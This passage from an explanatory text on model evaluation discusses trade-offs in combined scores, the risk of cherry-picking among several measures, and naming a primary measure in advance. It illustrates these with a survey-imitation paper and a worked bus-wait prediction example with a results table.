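$$0.6 - 4\lambda \quad \text{for A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 - 0.8\lambda \quad \text{for B}$$

The two models have equal scores at $\lambda = 0.125$, where a minute of mean error is worth 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. Model A is better below that value, and B is better above it. A combined score hides this trade-off unless $\lambda$ and both components are reported with it. If a minimum accuracy is required, it may be clearer to choose the model with the lowest mean error among those that reach it.

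Maier-Hein et al. and Schneider et al. both recommend several measures because no single one covers everything that matters. But researchers may then advertise whichever result looks best. If two models are equally good and five measures rank them independently at random, each model has a 97% chance of leading on at least one. Real measures are related, so the chance is lower but can still be high.

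*MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an example of full reporting. It compares four ways of making language models imitate survey respondents, including the paper's own method. On a question about income inequality, GPT-5.2 had the lowest mean error (0.812) when it received only demographic facts, the most answers within one grade (81.9%) when it also received an invented life story, and the highest weighted kappa (0.128) when a model had guessed the respondent's relevant traits. Any of these three methods could have been presented as the best. The paper reports all the scores, although its own method led on none of them for this question and model.

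The best compromise is to name one primary measure in advance and publish the others whatever the results. Developers can then tune for the primary measure, and readers with different needs can use the rest.

### A report on the two bus models

To report the ten-item bus example in full, suppose the true waits were 0, 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16, 18 and 20 minutes, and model A was also right on both trips that model B answered exactly. The baseline always answers 9 minutes, a typical wait on earlier trips.

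The user is a passenger who leaves two minutes to spare, so the primary measure is the share of answers within two minutes of the correct one. The evaluator announced this measure before the test, along with the rule that a missing answer counts as an answer of nine minutes.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes (primary) | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Exactly right | 60% | 20% | 10% |
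| Within 1 minute | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| Within 5 minutes | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Within 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Mean error | 4.0 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| RMSE | 6.32 | 0.89 | 6.56 |
| Largest error | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Missing answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's lead on the primary measure would hold at any tolerance from 1 minute to just under 10 minutes. A is exactly right far more often than the baseline, but its four large misses leave its RMSE only slightly lower than the baseline's. The penalty for missing answers has no effect because both models answered every time.

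B's mean error is 3.2 minutes lower than A's, but the paired 95% interval, which is approximate because the sample is so small, runs from 0.4 minutes higher to 6.8 minutes lower. On the primary measure, B succeeded on four trips where A failed, and A never succeeded where B failed. Two equally good models would produce a four-to-nothing split, either way, one time in eight. A's lead in exact answers is also four to nothing, so it is no more certain. If the pattern continued for five more trips, the split on the primary measure would be six to nothing, which chance would produce only about 3% of the time. For now, B is the better choice for this passenger, but the evidence is weak.
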